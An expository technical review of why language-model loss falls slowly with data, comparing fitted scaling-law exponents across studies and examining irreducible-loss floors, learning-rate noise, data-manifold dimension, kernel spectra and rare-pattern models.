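Standard errors understate the uncertainty because they are calculated for one formula and one set of runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs to estimate how the best split between model size and data changes with compute. The exponent for that split was 0.67 when the fit used only models with up to 4 billion parameters, 0.56 after trimming those runs, and 0.48 with the full set. In the three-term formula, this exponent depends only on the loss exponents α and β, so they are likely to be sensitive to the choice of runs as well.

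A close fit also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the three-term formula describes the original Chinchilla runs well but doesn't predict larger ones very well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. But it concludes that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them needs care.

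### The measurements side by side

The error measure in this table is cross-entropy unless the second column gives another.

| Source | What the models learned | Range | Exponents | Floor fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, fixed model size (token error rate) | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | Data 0.36 and 0.30 | Yes |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, best model size (token error rate) | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | Data 0.128 | No |
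| Hestness and colleagues | Words; characters | Up to 40% and 4% of a billion-word dataset | Data 0.066; 0.094 | No |
| Hestness and colleagues | Speech (character error rate) | Up to 11,940 hours | Data 0.30 | No |
| Hestness and colleagues | Images (first guess; cross-entropy; first five guesses) | 1–800 images per class | Data 0.31; 0.35; 0.49 | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text | Up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens | Size 0.076, data 0.095, compute 0.050 | No |
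| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text, fixed model size | As above | Steps 0.76 | Yes, through the model-size term |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | 70 million–16 billion parameters, 5–500 billion tokens | Size 0.34, data 0.28 | Yes (1.69) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Text | 240 of the same runs | Size 0.35, data 0.37 | Yes (1.82) |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Text, each model size separately | The same reconstructed runs | Data 0.3–0.6, mean 0.41 | Yes, one per model size |
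| Barkeshli and colleagues | Web text, two-layer models | 100 tokens of context | Size 0.35, data 0.51 | Yes, one per curve |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Web text, dense; 32 experts | Up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 80 billion tokens | Size 0.18, data 0.20; size 0.16, data 0.27 | Yes (1.36) |
| Shukor and colleagues | Text and images, dense; mixture of experts | 0.3–4 billion active parameters, up to 400 billion tokens | Size 0.30, data 0.34; size 0.71, data 0.37 | Yes (1.90; 2.16) |
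| Shukor and colleagues | Text and images, dense | As above | Compute 0.049 | No |
| Videau and colleagues | Text | 100 million–6.4 billion parameters, 1–512 billion tokens | Size and data about 0.3 | Not needed |
| Ni and colleagues | Text, diffusion models | Up to 11 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens | Size 0.38, data 0.38 | Yes (2.41) |
| Ni and colleagues | Text, diffusion models, repeated data | Many passes | Size 0.42, data 0.13 | Dropped |
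| *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* | Repeated data | Best number of passes | Data 0.17 | Yes (1.25) |
| *Predict before you train* | Particle jets | Grid of model sizes and data | Size 0.23, data 0.06 | Yes |
| Sharipov and colleagues | Gene activity in cells | 1.3–84 million parameters, 38–362 million cells | Size 0.81, data 0.57 | Yes (2.90) |

Exponents are far below 1/2 in the fits to total language-modelling loss, the particle jets, and Ludziejewski and colleagues' dense models. In most of the recent work on large models that accounts for a floor, the data exponent is closer to 1/2, usually between 0.3 and 0.4, so halving the data term takes about six to ten times as much data. A few exponents reach or exceed 1/2, but they come from shallow networks, narrow ranges of data, or quantities other than fresh tokens.

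## How much of the slowness comes from irreducible loss and other floors?

Leaving the loss floor out of the fit explains much of the gap between the exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 in early language-model studies and the 0.3 to 0.5 found in most later ones. It explains much less of the remaining gap between those later exponents and 1/2. Several effects can flatten a loss curve, but only some behave like a constant that can be subtracted.

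### Four things that flatten a loss curve

The entropy of the text, E, sets the lowest floor, and a model of fixed size levels off above it. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a model with 100 million parameters would settle about 0.80 nats above E even with unlimited data. The gap is 0.36 nats for a billion parameters and 0.08 for Chinchilla's 70 billion. Anyone who fits a curve to runs of a single model size will find this plateau and may mistake it for E.

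A constant learning rate leaves a floor of its own. The simplest case is a loss with one parameter, w, and an excess of hw²/2 above the minimum, where h is the curvature. The true gradient is hw, but each measured gradient also contains random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and then shifts it by η times the noise. If v is the average squared distance from the minimum, each step changes it to

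(1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²

The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds to it. They balance at v = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), where the excess loss, hv/2, is

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)) ≈ ησ²/4

as long as ηh is small. The curvature drops out of the approximation because a steeper valley keeps w closer to the bottom but also makes the loss rise faster with distance.

Suppose h and σ² are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and w starts at 1. The excess loss begins at 0.5, falls to about 0.026 within roughly 30 steps, and stays there however long training continues. A learning rate of 0.01 lowers the floor to 0.0025, but reaching it takes about ten times as many steps.

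Lowering the learning rate during training removes the floor. If step k uses a rate of 1/(hk), then w after K steps is minus the average of the K noise values, divided by h. The average excess loss is then σ²/(2hK), which in the example is 0.0005 after 1,000 steps and still falling. The noise averages out in the same way when more tosses improve the estimate of a coin's bias.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* models language model training as many such problems side by side, each with its own curvature. Larger batches reduce the variance of the gradient noise and therefore the loss it causes. The three-term formula has no term for this noise, so fitting the formula adds any loss the noise still causes at the end of training to E or one of the other constants.

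Most scaling studies leave little learning-rate noise in the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues by default lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, and Videau and colleagues lowered it to one millionth in their own runs. The noise matters more for losses measured partway through a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues objected to Kaplan's 2020 fits because they used such losses.

Random variation between training runs makes small improvements in loss hard to measure, but it does not limit what models can learn. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed moves the loss by about 0.02 nats. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, doubling the data from 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.044 nats, and doubling it from a trillion lowers it by 0.019. At a trillion tokens, a single pair of runs could easily show no improvement. This variation adds noise at the largest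 scales, where the data contain the most information about the irreducible loss E, but it does not bias the exponent in a particular direction.

### What an omitted floor does to the slope

The size of the distortion follows from the formula for the loss. With unlimited parameters, L = E + R, where R = B/D^β is the reducible loss. The slope on log-log axes is the change in L for a small proportional change in D, divided by L. The constant E contributes nothing to that change, and the change in R is −βR. Dropping the minus sign gives

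apparent exponent = β × R/L

The apparent exponent is therefore the true one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, which shrinks as training goes on.

Besiroglu and colleagues' fit with unlimited parameters is L = 1.8172 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, which gives the following values.

| Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Reducible share | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.064 | 2.881 | 37% | 0.135 |
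| 10 billion | 0.458 | 2.276 | 20% | 0.074 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.015 | 10% | 0.036 |

Every tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the reducible loss throughout the table. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the irreducible loss E dominates the formula, and all ways of dividing the compute between model size and data give practically the same loss.

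Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment that separates the two exponents. Adding a string of random tokens to every training text would raise the loss by a constant, because nobody can predict them, but leave the rest of the learning problem unchanged. If the constant were 1 nat, the apparent exponent at 10 billion tokens would drop from 0.074 to 0.051. The team concluded that distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure of performance, and that a small reduction in that distance might reflect a large improvement in quality.

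### Does this explain the exponent of 0.095?

Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 falls within the table's range. Besiroglu and colleagues' curve has an average slope of 0.093 between 1 billion and 23 billion tokens, the upper part of the range Kaplan and colleagues covered. So a reducible loss that falls with an exponent of 0.37 can look almost exactly like Kaplan and colleagues' result once the irreducible loss is added.

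The agreement is partly luck. The two studies used different text and tokenized it differently. Kaplan and colleagues also tested datasets as small as 22 million tokens. Over their full range, the later curve would have an average slope of about 0.15, falling from 0.26 at the smallest size to 0.06 at the largest. Kaplan and colleagues saw no such departure from a straight line.

Their experiment also differed in allowing repeated data, which may matter. They trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when loss on unseen text no longer improved, so the model could see the same text many times. Repeated data has given low exponents even in fits that include a floor.

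The team did offer a rough estimate of the entropy of text, 1.7 nats per token, based on where two of their trends crossed. Loss fell as compute to the power −0.050, but compute-efficient training increased the amount of data so slowly that the data trend implied a limit of only about −0.03. The trends crossed at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. The team conjectured that a transformer would have extracted all the reliable information in the text at that point, but they called the numbers highly uncertain.

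Subtracting a floor of 1.7 from the fitted curve raises the average exponent over the full range from 0.095 to 0.26. But the resulting curve is no longer a power law, because its slope rises from 0.16 at the small end to 0.51 at the large end. A floor could plausibly explain much of the low exponent, but we can't tell how much from these runs alone.

### The test on the Pythia models

Barkeshli and colleagues isolated the effect of a constant term by comparing two fits to the same losses. The losses came from six models of different sizes in Pythia, an openly released family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text collection. An earlier study had fitted these losses with a pure power law in model size. Adding a constant to the power law changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

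An extra constant always improves a fit, and six points are few for a curve with three constants. Still, this comparison holds the models, text and training fixed, unlike the comparison between Kaplan's exponent and Besiroglu's. The exponent here is for model size, and because all six models saw the same amount of data, the fitted floor includes both E and the loss due to limited data. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the same correction to apply to the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language in 2020.

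### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to tell apart

Including a floor means estimating it, and a small error in the estimate can change the exponent substantially. The total losses in the table at 10 billion and 100 billion tokens are 2.276 and 2.015, which give an exponent of 0.37 if the floor is 1.82. Assuming a floor 0.1 nats lower would reduce the exponent to 0.27, and assuming one 0.1 nats higher would raise it to 0.57. An error of about 5% in E can therefore move the exponent from well below the square-root rate to above it.

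The two versions of the Chinchilla fit show the same trade-off, in which a higher floor with a steeper fall looks almost the same as a lower floor with a gentler fall over a limited range of data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor E at 1.69 and the data exponent β at 0.28, while Besiroglu and colleagues estimated them at 1.82 and 0.37. With unlimited parameters and unrounded constants, the two curves stay within 0.02 nats of each other from 5 billion to 100 billion tokens, but end up 0.12 nats apart as the data grows without limit.

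Even small differences add up over 240 runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues could decisively reject the original values. Of the five constants, only E and β differed significantly between the two fits. But the fits were close overall, which helps to explain how an optimiser that stopped too early could produce a curve that looked reasonable.

Changing the formula shifts the fitted floor much more. Videau and colleagues fitted the three-term formula and their own alternative to the same sets of runs. With unlimited parameters, the data term in their alternative falls with an exponent of kβ, where k is the formula's outer power, so kβ is the value to compare with the three-term formula's data exponent.

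| Runs | Formula | Fitted floor | Data exponent with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Three-term, Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla | Three-term, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.37 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs | Three-term | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Videau and colleagues' own runs | Alternative | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| 404 published runs | Three-term | 0.45 | 0.24 |
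| 404 published runs | Alternative | 0.03 | 0.16 |

For each set of runs, the fit with the lower floor has the lower exponent. Videau and colleagues warn against reading the fitted floor of 0.03 as evidence that text has almost no entropy. None of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so the runs measure the total loss but can't separate a constant from a term that falls very slowly. Still, the alternative formula's better forecasts are some reason to take the lower exponents seriously.

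Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how many different curves can fit the same losses. The standard procedure starts an optimiser from many points and keeps the best result, but it can't guarantee that this is the best possible fit. They developed a search that can guarantee this. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards a box when that error is larger than the error of the best fit found so far.

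One test fitted a power law plus a constant to ten artificial losses, generated with 2% noise from a curve that had no floor. The curve's exponent was 0.47 at small scale and 0.33 at larger scale. The fitted formula could represent this change of slope only through its constant, so the change appeared as a floor. Two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates that differed 75-fold for the compute needed to reach the same loss at 300 times the largest training run. Every fit within 1% of the best put the loss at that scale between 0.12 and 0.24, while the curve that generated the data continues down to about 0.045.

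The disagreement is also large for real models. Using four published collections of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The full uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis treats each loss as exact even though it was measured with only one random seed.

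### Estimates of the floor from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on a value for the entropy of text, and there is no single value, because loss in nats per token depends on token length. Kaplan and colleagues' tokens averaged 4.3 characters, so their guess of 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. If the tokens were twice as long, the floor for the same text would be 3.4 nats per token. The apparent exponent would not change, because the reducible and total loss would both double.

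The floor also depends on the kind of text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the three-term formula and found floors of about 1.86 for models trained on Wikipedia and 1.37 for models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories.

The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Around 1950, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and took the results to suggest that the remaining uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the exercise with language models and found that in many texts the uncertainty keeps falling up to at least 10,000 characters. A model with a short context therefore approaches a higher floor than one that can use a whole chapter. This was probably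 true of Barkeshli and colleagues' small networks.

Unlike a fitted floor, a measured loss gives an upper limit on the entropy, apart from sampling error. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured loss of 2.56 nats per token. But that loss also includes whatever the model has failed to learn, and separating that part from the entropy is the original problem. For the Chinchilla runs, Videau and colleagues' refits put the floor at 1.91 with the three-term formula and 1.85 with their own. With the two earlier fits, that makes four estimates from essentially the same experiments, spread over about 0.2 nats.

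### What a floor cannot explain

The entropy of text adds a constant, E, to the total loss. This can hide progress on a graph, but it doesn't change how fast the reducible loss falls. Fits that include E still give exponents of only 0.3 to 0.4, so if the estimate of E is about right, something else must cause the slow convergence.

The fitted irreducible loss, E, might be wrong. A square-root curve with a floor of about 1.95 stays within 0.03 nats of Besiroglu and colleagues' curve from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. Results vary enough between seeds that we could not tell the two curves apart from a handful of runs. All 240 runs together are enough to distinguish them if the three-term formula is right, because the fitted exponent is more than six standard errors below 1/2. Longer runs would test this more directly, because at a trillion tokens the square-root curve predicts a loss 0.08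 nats higher.

Other evidence suggests that an error in the estimated floor doesn't fully explain the slowness. Videau and colleagues also got estimates near 0.3 from rates of change, in which any constant cancels. Their alternative formula gives a lower floor and a reducible loss that falls even more slowly, so the error in E can also go in the other direction.

The argument applies only to floors that are constant. If the noise left at the end of training shrinks slowly as runs get longer, it is part of the reducible loss and can lower the exponent. The same is true of structure in the text that a model learns only from a great deal of data, which can look like entropy in runs too short for the model to learn it.

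## Does the dimension of the data slow learning?

The dimension of the data is the number of independent ways its inputs can vary. When it is high, even the best possible learner improves slowly, because any practical set of examples leaves most of the possibilities unexplored. This effect alone can produce exponents near 0.1. Experiments with artificial data closely match this prediction, but the evidence for language models is weak.

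### Why many dimensions need so much data

Suppose a learner has to estimate a quantity that varies smoothly along a line. It can divide the line into cells, find an example in each cell and use that example to predict the rest of the cell. Narrower cells make the predictions more accurate, but halving their width doubles the number of examples needed. On a square, halving the width takes four times as many examples, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many, which is about a thousand times in ten dimensions and a million times in twenty. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

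If the examples are noisy, the learner needs several per cell to average out the noise. With n examples and cells of width h, each cell contains about n·h^d examples, so averaging leaves a squared error proportional to 1/(n·h^d). Ignoring the variation within a cell adds a squared error proportional to h². The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the total then falls as n^(−2/(2+d)).

Smoother functions are easier to learn because a curve fitted within each cell can follow them more closely than a constant. Let s be the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives of the function that stay bounded. The squared error then falls as

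n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of smoothness s. This rate is the minimax rate, meaning the best achievable in the worst case.

| Dimension d | Exponent, s = 1 | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent, s = 2 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
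| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.29 | 11 times | 0.44 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 50 | 0.04 | 67 million times | 0.07 | about 12,000 times |

The exponent is 1/2 only when the dimension d is twice the smoothness s, and it approaches 1 when the function is very smooth for its dimension. With s = 1, it falls to 0.1 at 18 dimensions. The rate describes the worst case, as the bounds for gradient descent do, so a particular function may be much easier to learn.

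Taken at face value, the formula implies that learning would be impractically slow for most real problems. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, which for s = 1 gives an exponent of about 0.00001. Networks learn from photographs far faster than that. The usual explanation is that real data lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of a vase on a turntable form a one-dimensional curve, however many pixels they have, because only the angle changes. The manifold's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, cite estimates of about 20 for the image collection CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet.

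### The 4/d argument

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) applies the same reasoning to model size. It assumes unlimited data and a network that uses its N parameters to divide the manifold into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network predicts a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to the cell's width, so its squared error falls as N^(−2/d).

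Many networks can do better than that. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so a network of such units computes a function made of flat, tilted pieces. A tilted piece matches both the value and the slope of a smooth target, which leaves an error proportional to the square of the width. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width and falls as

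N^(−4/d)

Excess cross-entropy has the same exponent because it also rises with the square of the error when the error is small. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive this assuming that every predicted probability is at least some fixed positive value. Their bound gets looser as that value gets smaller.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the argument in a setting where they could choose the dimension. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. They then measured the intrinsic dimension of the students' final hidden layer from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with probability 2^(−d), which is one in four in two dimensions and about one in a thousand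 in ten. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout.

Two variations also matched the predictions. When Sharma and Kaplan replaced the squared error with the error raised to another power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d. They also built teachers by adding separate functions of three or six inputs. The measured dimension was then roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the part with the largest dimension, presumably because the students learned each part separately. The total dimension can therefore overstate the difficulty of a problem, so they treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent that generic functions should come close to.

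### Variance-limited and resolution-limited learning

The cell argument covers only one way a network can fall short. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues distinguished two regimes each for data and model size.

In the variance-limited regime, the network is small and the data plentiful. The network is already close to the best it can do, and its remaining excess loss comes from the random choice of dataset. This excess falls as 1/D, whatever the data's dimension, as it does for the coin and for other models with a fixed number of parameters. Similarly, when a very wide network trains on a small fixed dataset, its loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network in proportion to one over the width. The team confirmed both exponents of 1 on real datasets with several architectures and loss functions. The experiments that varied dataset size used networks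 with only about a thousand parameters, and those that varied width used only about a hundred training examples.

In the resolution-limited regime, either data or model size is effectively unlimited and the other is the bottleneck. When data is the bottleneck, a large network fits every training example and has to interpolate between them. The distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss falls slowly when d is large. The team proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) under their smoothness assumptions. For generic functions and piecewise linear networks, they expected an exponent of 4/d, the same as for model size.

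Bahri and colleagues consider this second regime closer to how people train networks in practice. The Chinchilla runs are consistent with that view. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately and found data exponents of 0.3 to 0.6, but the exponents would have been near 1 if the runs had been variance-limited.

### The same exponents from a spectrum

An equivalent account uses directions instead of cells. It applies to a model that computes a fixed set of features from each input and learns only how to weight them. One can recombine the features into uncorrelated directions and rank these by how much the data vary along each. The amounts of variation are the eigenvalues of the model's kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs' features are. The eigenvalues together form the kernel's spectrum.

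Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and the target function depends on all directions to a similar degree. With n examples, the model can learn roughly the first n directions. The remaining loss is the sum of the later eigenvalues, which is proportional to n^(−a). A model with unlimited data but only N features misses the directions after the N-th, so the exponent for model size is also a.

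High dimension makes the spectrum fall slowly. On a simple d-dimensional surface, the directions are waves. The number of waves up to frequency f grows as f^d, so the k-th wave has a frequency of about k^(1/d). Smooth kernels give little weight to high frequencies, but when d is large, frequency rises very slowly with k. For a kernel with t continuous derivatives, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as 1/k^(1+t/d). If they fall no faster, a equals t/d, and the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

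The spectral account needs only a power-law spectrum, whether or not a manifold produced it. *Spectral Reach* (2026) derives that the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel inherit their rate of decay from the data, because the part of the kernel that is linear in the inputs has the slowest-falling eigenvalues and dominates at high ranks. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) studies how power laws pass through random layers, and notes that scaling also depends on the complexity of the target and on how the features change during training.

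*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) added training time. In its model, the k-th direction accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k^b. Gradient descent learns that direction in time proportional to k^b, so after t steps it has learned about t^(1/b) directions, and the loss falls as t^(−a/b). With a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.5 for data or model size but 0.4 for steps. A single pass over fresh data has no separate data limit, so the slower exponent for steps applies.

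The team tested the model on a network trained to distinguish animals from inanimate objects in small images. They measured a as 0.15 and b as 2, so the theory predicts a compute exponent of a/(1 + b), or 0.05. Networks with features frozen at their initial values followed this prediction very closely. Ordinary networks, which change their features as they train, had a substantially larger exponent, so they improved faster with compute.

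A spectrum measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the exponent after training. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), random features are known to preserve the exponent of the input spectrum almost exactly, but nobody had established how training changes that exponent when the kernel evolves. Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models. They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows, while deep networks may escape it.

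### How well dimension predicts real exponents

For teacher and student networks, Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 4/d for both data and model size. The fit was less clear for standard image datasets. Sharma and Kaplan had found good agreement for simple networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, though overfitting made the exponent hard to measure. On ImageNet, a dimension of 40 gives 4/d = 0.1, well below the 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured for data.

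Other image experiments support the more general idea that the structure of the inputs determines the exponent. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, the data exponent did not visibly change, but adding random noise to the images affected it strongly.

For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions in the later layers of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). Kaplan and colleagues' model-size exponent of 0.076 satisfies the inequality α ≥ 4/d, since 4/90 is only 0.044, but it implies a dimension (4/α) of about 53, far below the measured value. Subtracting the irreducible loss widens the gap, since Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11.5.

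Havrilla and Liao's predictions matched measured exponents much more closely. They proved that suitable transformers can achieve Stone's rate on a manifold, apart from logarithmic factors, for functions with smoothness s of at most 1. For s = 1, they predicted a data exponent of 2/(2 + d) and estimated the dimension d from the final layer of a trained language model. They then trained models with 125 million parameters on web pages, database code and simple children's stories. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions.

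Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the total loss, so the exponents they measured are only apparent. Their theorem assumes there is no noise and the error can fall to zero, so its predictions should be compared with exponents for reducible loss. If a third of the total loss was reducible, an apparent exponent of 0.12 would correspond to a true one of 0.36. Their estimates of 15 to 20 dimensions for text imply exponents of only 0.09 to 0.12, while most recent fits that allow for irreducible loss give 0.3 to 0.4. Text would need about 3.5 dimensions to produce Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.366 with s = 1.

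The theory also links the two exponents without an estimate of d. If α is 2/d and the data exponent β is 2/(2 + d), then β must equal α/(1 + α). For the original Chinchilla fit, this predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. For the corrected fit, it predicts 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37. The formula requires the data exponent to be smaller than α, but Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that in practice it is usually slightly larger.

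None of this contradicts the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the error. Text may be easier to learn than the hardest function of the same dimension, in which case the dimension alone does not determine how slowly a language model learns.

The theory is hard to test because the dimension is uncertain. Havrilla and Liao estimated about 16 dimensions for web text and Sharma and Kaplan more than 90, using networks of nearly the same size but different estimators and different ways of sampling tokens. Sharma and Kaplan warn that their method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates. They also found only about 7 dimensions among the tokens of a single passage, and concluded that one number may not describe the manifold well. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 dimensions for models with 124 million to 1.5 billion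 parameters.

Researchers don't agree on the constant in the formula either. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α instead of 4/α and infers a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) estimates one constant of its theory separately from model size and from data, and gets slightly different values. Its data experiments used at most 800,000 tokens, and its fits left out the loss floor.

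### Does text have a manifold at all?

Text is made of discrete words, with no halfway point between "cat" and "treaty", whereas one photograph can change gradually into another. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that sequences of discrete tokens have "no obvious data manifold", so the explanation based on the data's dimension does not seem to apply to them. Their transformers followed power laws even on random walks, which have no evident manifold, with high exponents of 0.75 for data and about 1.0 for model size. The experiment shows that power laws can arise in other ways, but it does not rule out dimension as a cause of low exponents elsewhere.

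The standard reply is that the relevant manifold lies inside the network. A language model's later layers combine the token embeddings into representations of the whole context, where two differently worded passages that lead to similar predictions can end up close together. Sharma and Kaplan define the manifold by the features needed for the task and allow it to depend on the network as well as the data. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar view.

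Token embeddings do not form a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a gently curved d-dimensional surface, this number grows as the distance to the power d. In all four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the growth rate changed abruptly around many tokens, and the local dimension varied widely. The surface must therefore be sharply curved or not a manifold at all. This result applies only to the input embeddings, so the final layers, where Havrilla and Liao measured dimension, may be smoother. It is still a reason to treat the estimates with caution, because a standard estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold.

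Measuring the manifold in the network's internal representations instead of in the data also weakens the explanation, because the dimension then depends partly on training and can be measured only after a model is trained. The dimension may still predict how larger models will perform, if it stays the same as they grow, but it is no longer evidence that the data alone made learning slow.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes a model in which dimension matters for some datasets but not others. The model treats a dataset as clusters of situations that call for the same behaviour. If one huge cluster dominates, learning means resolving a single manifold, and its dimension sets the exponent. If there are many separate clusters of very different sizes, and each is easy enough to learn, progress depends on how often the rarer ones appear in the data,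 and the predicted data exponent is 0.5. Brill confirmed the predicted scaling only with a nearest-neighbour method on simulated clusters, but suggests that language probably falls into the many-cluster case because its tasks and subjects are so varied.

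## Do rare patterns and long-range dependence in text slow learning?

If language consists of many separate things to learn, as Brill suggests, progress depends on how often the rare ones appear. Some words also depend on words much earlier in the text, and this dependence weakens with distance. Either property can make the total loss fall slowly even when each pattern is easy to learn. A 2026 theory based on this weakening dependence closely predicts the exponents of small language models, but its tests cover only short stretches of text and don't subtract the irreducible loss.

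### Waiting for rare patterns

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model that can learn more slowly than the square-root rate. Because models with a fixed number of parameters typically end up at one of the classical rates, Hutter conjectured that exponents below 1/2 require data of unbounded complexity. In the resulting model, each example pairs a pattern from an infinite list with its correct answer. The learner memorises these pairs, so it is right when it has seen the pattern before and wrong when the pattern is new.

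If pattern k makes up a share p_k of all examples, the chance that n examples have all missed it is (1 − p_k)^n. The expected error is the chance that the next example shows an unseen pattern:

error = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

Each term shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the error would eventually fall exponentially too if the list of patterns were finite. An endless list always contains patterns too rare to have appeared yet.

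Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). After n examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the patterns with frequencies well above 1/n and has missed most of those with frequencies well below it. Leaving out constant factors, the boundary lies at the rank k where

k^(−(1+a)) = 1/n, so k = n^(1/(1+a))

Adding up the frequencies of all patterns beyond rank k gives a total proportional to k^(−a). Inserting the boundary gives

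unseen share ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 0.5, the most common pattern makes up 38% of the examples and the hundredth only 0.04%. The boundary rank grows as n^(2/3) and the unseen share falls as n^(−1/3). A thousand examples contain about 140 patterns, and 9.4% of future examples will still be unfamiliar. Eight thousand examples contain about 565 patterns and reduce the unfamiliar share only to 4.7%, because most of the extra examples repeat patterns the learner already knows.

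The exponent is 1/2 when a = 1 and lower when a is smaller. To match Besiroglu and colleagues' data exponent of 0.366, a would have to be about 0.58.

Real text rarely has a single correct continuation, so Hutter also considered noisy answers, which the learner has to average over repeated sightings of the same pattern. The squared error then consists of a floor set by the noise, a term that falls at the classical rate of 1/n because of the averaging, and the same n^(−a/(1+a)) term as before. This last term falls more slowly, so it dominates the 1/n term once n is large.

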